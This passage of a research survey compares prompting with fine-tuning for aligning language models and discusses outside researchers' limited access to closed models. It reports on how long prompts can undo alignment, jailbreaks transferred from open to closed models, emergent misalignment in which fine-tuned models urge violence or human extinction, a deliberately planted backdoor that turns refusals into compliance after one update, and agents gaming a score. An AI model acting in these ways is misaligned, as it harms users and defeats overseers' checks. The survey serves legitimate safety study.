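LIMA is a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA did less well on safety. Only 13 of its training prompts were harmful, and it answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious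 intent.

LIMA still changed the weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) asked whether a prompt could do the same job. They first measured how much alignment training changes a model. The chat version of Llama 2 7B answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly conveyed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

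These figures understate the change because the base model was always continuing the chat model's text. In a 250-token reply, the remaining 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and any of them can determine what follows. If the chat model starts a reply to a patient with "Call" where the base model would have started with "Rest", the base model may still agree on every later word once it is given "Call".

Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, for base models. The 1,011-token prompt contains general instructions and three example questions with answers. One example asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests better options. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies to 1,000 requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of the scores for six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

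| Base model | Overall: URIAL | Overall: maker's tuned version | Safety: URIAL | Safety: maker's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With only a simple question template, Llama 2 70B scored 3.33 overall and 1.50 for safety, so the prompt made a large difference. Lin and colleagues also found cases where tuning seemed to have damaged the model. Mistral 7B's answer with URIAL correctly stated that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version's answer denied it. Pan and colleagues also give lost knowledge as one reason not to change a model's weights. But Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

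URIAL also needs a base model, which makers of closed models rarely offer. The clinic could use it on an open-weight base model, but not on the finished assistants that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

### The gap in conversation

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which they could use only through OpenAI's programme for researchers. They used MT-Bench, an established test in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 grades both replies from 1 to 10.

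| Base model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first replies, URIAL beat tuning with only two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both from the original study. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-reply score rose by 1.6 points with tuning and by 0.1 with URIAL. Meta's later tuning evidently improved replies in ways that URIAL's three examples could not.

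Part of URIAL's success also came from having the model always pick its most probable token, as Lin and colleagues did. With that setting, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first replies without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues put as many as 250 examples into the prompt, but scores for first replies stopped improving after 10 to 30. Choosing examples by search worked better than adding more. Three examples added this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-reply score from 6.95 to 7.81, still short of the tuned model's 8.27.

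Second replies got worse as the number of examples grew, probably because every example ended after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two exchanges each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept the single exchanges and added three two-exchange examples under a separate label, it rose to 6.71. The tuned model scored 7.73. A clinic that puts example replies in its prompt should therefore include whole conversations.

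Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. With Mistral 7B, the two did about equally well on first replies when given up to 50 examples, the number OpenAI's guide suggested for a first fine-tuning attempt. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. But fine-tuning was better on second replies with both models, even though the examples each had only one exchange.

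### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) calls the idea that alignment only unlocks existing abilities "at best, an over-simplification". If the idea were right, a few examples should bring most of the possible gain. The paper found instead that scores in mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that need several facts kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. In mathematics and multi-fact questions, a handful of examples changed the model's style, but much of the improvement came only with more examples.

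*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the shallow part of alignment from the rest. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Such changes were enough to make the model safe and remove toxic replies, but they left a gap in arithmetic and truthfulness. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for safety and avoiding toxicity, the behaviours people most often mean by alignment.

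Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using the model

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, all compressed, so the measure puts prompting and training on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

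On school mathematics problems, the base models initially scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 545-byte program raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. Following precise instructions took more information. On IFEval, which checks whether replies meet exact constraints, the base models needed about 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores. Among the shortest programs, prompts mostly worked best, but their gains were modest. Training on small datasets worked better at medium lengths, and adapters worked best at the longest.

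The results for finished models are more relevant to the clinic. After post-training, scores hardly improved with programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes, so a short prompt could carry nearly all the useful information. However, post-training had included training data for both tests, which may explain part of this result. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured abilities, not safety or tone, and deliberately call their models "adapted" instead of "aligned". The clinic wants to correct a fault that post-training left or caused, which may take more information than adapting a model to a task it has already been trained on.

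### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Theorists have studied text prompts together with two more powerful methods, soft prompts and prefix-tuning. A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors placed before the text, and prefix-tuning adds trained vectors inside the model's layers. Both require access that closed APIs don't give. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines how far any of these methods can match full fine-tuning.

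Their argument concerns attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the current one. An attention head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and outputs a weighted average of their contents. A prefix adds more tokens to this average. If it takes a share α of the total weight, then

new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × prefix's contribution

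Petrov and colleagues proved that prompts and prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, and concluded that they cannot teach a model tasks that need new attention patterns. Suppose an attention head gives "chest" a weight of 20% and "cough" 40% in a patient's message. If a prefix takes half the total weight, these fall to 10% and 20%, but "cough" still gets twice the weight of "chest". Fine-tuning could reverse the order. Prompts and prefixes can still draw on patterns the model already has.

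The ratio is exactly fixed only within a single layer, and only if that layer's input from the patient's message stays the same. In a deep model, the prefix changes the next layer's input, so attention can shift there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured large shifts of this kind in real language models. Prefix-tuning still performed badly, so the paper considers other causes, including the prefix's small share of attention when the input is long. The theorem therefore proves that training can do more, but it doesn't identify any particular request that a deployed model will fail on.

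Other results seem to contradict it. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that even one attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt. Their prompt makes the network estimate each answer by averaging known answers to similar inputs. It supplies the knowledge that training would normally put into the weights, and better accuracy requires a longer prompt, larger vectors or a wider network. A clinic that can send only text can't use such a prompt, because soft prompts consist of vectors.

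*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed model can solve every task with a text prompt of limited length. A counting argument shows why. A 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16,600 bits, but specifying an arbitrary yes or no for each of 20,000 messages takes 20,000 bits, so no model can produce every assignment from such prompts. But the clinic doesn't need arbitrary assignments, because its rules follow medical reasoning that the model has mostly learned already.

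Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Searches such as GEPA therefore can't guarantee finding the best prompt efficiently, but a clinic needs only a good one. Their bound on overfitting is more practical. For a prompt's results on test examples to carry over to new ones, the test examples should outnumber the prompt's tokens, leaving aside some smaller factors. A clinic would therefore need roughly 1,000 messages of known urgency to test a 1,000-token prompt. It may well need fewer for a sensible prompt written by a person, because the bound has to cover strange prompts too.

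They also found that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. This result probably doesn't describe deployed models well, since Penda's tool worked even though its prompt included clinical protocols and national guidelines.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the prompt as evidence. A pretrained model bases its predictions on the kinds of text it has seen, and a prompt changes how much each kind counts. Some tasks have an ideal prompt, but others require changing the model's weights.

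*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward that any method can reach for a given KL divergence from the original model. In its tests on safety and summarising, best-of-n came close to that maximum. Training can therefore improve little on best-of-n at the same divergence, but it can go well beyond log n, the upper limit on best-of-n's divergence.

### Why some prompt can undo the alignment

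Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what a hostile user can do to an aligned model. They describe the model's output P as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone writes a prompt, and alignment makes it small. A prompt s changes the odds in favour of the bad part to

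α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

An attacker therefore writes text that the bad part would be more likely to produce. If each sentence adds β to the log-odds of the bad part on average, the two parts become equally likely after about log(1/α)/β sentences. This is 14 sentences when α is one in a million and β is 1, and making α a thousand times smaller adds only seven more. A long enough prompt brings out the bad behaviour as long as α is above zero.

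With further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues extend the result to conversations in which each message has to be short, and to models with a protective system prompt, which only forces the attacker to write more. The result also covers best-of-n, because a long enough attack can make all n replies bad. It applies to any method that makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, so it isn't a reason to prefer training to prompting.

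The assumption that harmful text is always possible holds in almost all deployed models, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. It is less certain that the bad part stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes, or that the attack fits in the model's context window. If a model has learned to answer hostile text with a refusal, such text may no longer favour the bad part, which would make β small. But in experiments on Meta's early LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues saw preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish, which would help the attacker.

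The theorem also covers only the model's own replies. If a separate program blocks a request or replaces a reply with a fixed message, the attacker has to defeat that program too.

### Comparing the methods behaviour by behaviour

A fair comparison of prompting and training would apply both to the same finished model, with the same examples and the same effort. Few available results meet all three conditions.

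**Instruction-following** has the best evidence. BPO roughly tied with DPO, and GEPA did slightly better than GRPO on IFBench with Qwen3 8B. But GEPA raised the IFBench score by less than 2 points, while three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's by about 20. This suggests that prompts compete better with modest training runs than with large ones, though the models and budgets differ, so it doesn't show that GEPA would have failed on Olmo 3.

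**Refusals** seem to need little change to a base model, given URIAL's safety scores and the results from changing only the final layer. Further training can weaken refusals in a model that already has them. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct succeeded more often after fine-tuning on harmless instructions in a set style, such as requests for lists. The effect was stronger when the attacks used the same style. Prompting leaves the refusal training in place, but these studies did not compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same finished model, so they don't show which adds new refusals more reliably.

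**Long conversations** favoured training in Zhao and colleagues' results, but their conversations had only two exchanges. Zhou and colleagues found that adding 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training data greatly improved its conversations, so a tuned model also needs suitable examples. Prompting has a further disadvantage if the prompt's share of the model's attention falls as the conversation grows. The clinic could repeat its main instruction with each new message and measure whether that helps.

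**Agent tasks** have produced mixed results. GEPA far outperformed GRPO on questions that required several searches, and Sayana and colleagues' trained prompter improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's results in simulated customer-service jobs. They did not train Flash's own weights, so their results don't show whether direct training would have done better. The developers of strong agents use vast amounts of reinforcement learning, as Reflection did for Beam. Even if prompts can teach a capable agent a company's rules, they may not be able to produce that capability.

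Whether these methods can replace training is hardest to judge when users are hostile. Lin and colleagues used a fixed list of 200 safety requests, and Zhao and colleagues left safety for later work. A fair test would let attackers adapt to each defence and give them the same number of attempts against each. A system prompt seems the weakest defence on its own, because the model reads it in the same stream of text as the attacker's message. An external check on the reply is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but Pan and colleagues' survey includes no common test that ranks such checks against training.

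### Changing the output or changing the model

Training changes how a model responds even to requests without the deployer's instructions, whereas a prompt changes the model's output probabilities only for requests that include it. Best-of-n and Aligner act on responses after the large model has written them, so they change only what reaches the patient.

One view is that a deployer can ignore the difference, because patients see only the final reply. Suppose the model conveys too little urgency in 10% of replies, and a checker corrects 95% of these. Patients then receive a bad reply 0.5% of the time, as they would from an unchecked model with a 0.5% error rate. The clinic can also read its prompt, change it in a minute and replace a faulty checker without retraining anything.

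The opposing view is that a model often does things the check doesn't cover. A clinic employee might connect another program to the same model and forget to include the prompt. An agent might make 20 tool calls before it writes the message that the checker reads. A hostile user might get the model to write a bad reply on every attempt. If the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each bad reply, the user has a 64% chance of getting at least one through in 20 attempts.

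Training doesn't reliably solve these problems either. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, it makes α smaller but may never bring it to zero. Lin and colleagues' comparison suggests that training leaves much of the base model's behaviour in place. Training can also change more than the deployer intended, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed, so a tuned model needs testing outside the task it was tuned for. A checker needs testing mainly on the kind of replies it will check.

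How much this matters to the clinic depends on what it lets the model do. If the model only drafts replies and every draft goes through a check, the clinic can judge the system by the replies that come out of that check. If the model also books appointments and orders prescriptions, the clinic has to check each action before it takes effect, whether or not it has trained the model.

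## What restricted access does to outside alignment research

A clinic can judge a system by its replies, but outside researchers often want to know why a model behaves as it does, or how it will behave after more training. Replies alone rarely answer either question. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is now shutting down, to answer some of these questions for closed models. Staff at the companies that make these models can still train and inspect any version of them.

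### Studies that need more than text

Researchers often study a flaw by creating it. They train one copy of a model on data that should cause the flaw and another on matching harmless data, then compare the two. Prompting a model to imitate the flaw can't show whether training would produce it. Testing whether a repair lasts also requires training the repaired model further and checking it again.

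Other studies need the model's activations. For example, a model may recognise an emergency when asked outright but write the patient a mild reply, and the reply alone doesn't show why. A researcher could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate the level of urgency from the activations as the model writes. If the probe detects an emergency, the model probably still represents the urgency but words its reply badly. If it doesn't, the conversation may have changed how the model assesses the case.

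Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that one is absent, because nobody can try every prompt. Outsiders who see only text also can't study the model separately from any filters the company has put around it. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open-weight models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

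*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends text-only access as the minimum for any audit. This access lets auditors test the actual system and see how it behaves in practice, with less risk to the company than opening the model further. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that such tests are valuable, but they question whether the tests are enough for a rigorous audit.

### Emergent misalignment

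Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code shows what outsiders can learn by training a closed model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained a control model on secure code. On questions unrelated to programming, the model trained on insecure code sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity, while the control did not. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

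*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48. Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to how widespread the misbehaviour was.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their controls both times. Three others did so once.

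With the open models, the researchers could also save a copy every five steps. The copies showed that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The researchers couldn't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't save copies partway through a pass through the training data. Instead they lowered the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

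Costa and Vicente (2026) compared closed and open models more directly in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two GPT models through OpenAI's API and two Qwen models through Tinker. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
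|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. Secure code lowered only the Qwen scores, so some of the drop in those models may come from the fine-tuning itself.

Costa and Vicente also wanted to know what had changed inside the models, but they could read activations only in the open ones. They prompted Qwen3 to play 1,000 different characters and found that its activations varied in fewer ways after training on insecure code. This suggests that the training had made the model's representations of different characters less distinct. They couldn't check whether the same had happened in GPT-4o.

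OpenAI's own researchers examined GPT-4o's internal activations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features people can often interpret. Of about 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most influential represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

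The team also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had received no safety training and found similar levels of misalignment. Outsiders could not have run either of these tests. But they could have discovered, as the team did, that further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Such work is becoming difficult to repeat on newer closed models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service never included GPT-5 or later models, so outsiders can't use it to repeat Betley and colleagues' experiment on them. Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment in o3-mini through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad advice. Microsoft's approved customers could in principle try the same with GPT-5, and researchers could use supervised tuning on Google's recent Flash models. In either case, the provider would have to allow training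 meant to make its model worse.

Earlier results will also become harder to check, because the tuned GPT-4o models go offline in January 2027. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) warned that companies often withdraw older models, even though researchers benefit from studying them after newer ones come out.

### Why queries can't certify a model that will change

Testing the current model more thoroughly does not solve the problem, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved. They start with a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is aligned in their sense if it gives none of these answers. Someone then updates its weights θ with one step of training on a dataset V:

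θ₊ = θ − α · ∇L(θ; V)

Here L is the training loss, ∇L its gradient and α the step size. The model is robust if it still gives no forbidden answer after the update, for any step size. Under mild technical conditions, no amount of querying the original model can establish that it is robust, for any dataset V, even an entirely harmless one.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. For example, a tiny network could multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂. Suppose the training example has x = 1, the loss falls by one unit for each unit the output falls, and α is 0.01. The gradient for each weight equals the other weight, so the update subtracts 0.01 × w₂ from w₁ and 0.01 × w₁ from w₂.

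| Network | w₁ and w₂ before | Output before | w₁ and w₂ after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | x | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98x |
| B | 10 and 0.1 | x | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

Before the update, no query can tell A from B. After the same update, A has barely changed and B outputs zero for everything.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with the weight matrices of two layers, replacing W₂W₁ with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁). A cancels out, so every answer stays the same, but the gradients change. They choose A so that one update on V makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. In a short summary, they state that a layer with h hidden units can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden answers, all of which appear after a single update.

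They also produced the effect in real language models, using a different method. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse harmful requests at first but comply after one update on 32 harmless instructions. The model responded safely to 95% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, before the update and to 9% after it. The ordinary Llama model stayed at 97%. When the update used mathematics problems instead, the altered model still responded safely to 92%. The training did not produce such a model at the smallest of the three step sizes they tried.

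Bakman and colleagues had to create this weakness deliberately, and they don't claim that ordinary training commonly causes it. Their theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how likely a normal model is to fail. Fine-tuning a model on a few likely datasets and testing it again gives better evidence than querying the original more. That evidence covers only the updates tried, and researchers with text-only access can't gather it.

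### What insiders can study

An Anthropic study from August 2026 helps to show which work needs a company's access. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train away ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and failing to signal uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU and built on whatever scored best.

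The best methods improved results on all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the failures but couldn't test and revise them. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Outsiders could repeat this part of the study. The agents trained open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of GPUs.

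An outsider could not have run the final experiment. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so 65% probably overstates the improvement, and the audit covers only part of what Anthropic's training aims to do. Still, whether so little data can achieve much of what a full alignment process does is an important question, and outsiders can't study it on a leading closed model because they only get the finished version.

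### Security and trade secrets

Companies have reason to limit access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or put a dangerous model into the wrong hands. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats how to balance these risks against researchers' needs as an unsolved problem.

Casper and colleagues reply that a company could run researchers' procedures on its own servers, so the weights would never leave the company. Researchers could first develop their tests on a mock model. For more sensitive work, they could come to the company's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already govern financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

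Even with these measures, some combinations of results could let an outsider reconstruct the weights, so a company needs a way to contest particular requests. Secure access also doesn't address another motive for secrecy that Casper and colleagues mention, the fear that an audit might reveal poor safety practices and expose the company to legal claims.

### Ways to widen access

Under structured access, the company keeps the weights but lets approved outsiders do more than ordinary customers can. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what researchers would need from it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* cites their work in concluding that current APIs are too shallow and inflexible for much outside research. Structured access could include base models, as OpenAI's researcher programme did when Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4.

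The company chooses whom to admit to such programmes. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends them for academics, who often can't afford to train large models themselves, but raises the question of how to stop them from reinforcing existing inequalities between institutions. A researcher who needs the company's permission may also hesitate to publish criticism of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company, a step its chief executive Dario Amodei had proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could in principle study unfinished models and activations, which would address the main gap between outsiders and staff. But they would need more than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues treat information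 about the model and time to work as separate requirements, and alignment researchers would also need permission to train the models and publish what they find. Even then, a few evaluators inside companies can't replace many independent groups testing their own ideas.

Researchers can study open-weight models without permission, but they have to show that their findings also hold for closed models. For large models, the evidence from emergent misalignment is encouraging. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples seemed aligned in ordinary tests but misbehaved when the prompt was about coding. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern. Small models are less reliable substitutes. A group that used Schreiber and Goldstein's setup only on models with fewer than 200 billion parameters might have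 concluded that the effect hardly existed.

The size of an effect carries over between models less well than its existence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 6% from Betley and colleagues, because the questions and training data were different. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways. A researcher can therefore use a large open-weight model to find out what might go wrong in a closed one, but has to test the closed model itself to learn how often it does.
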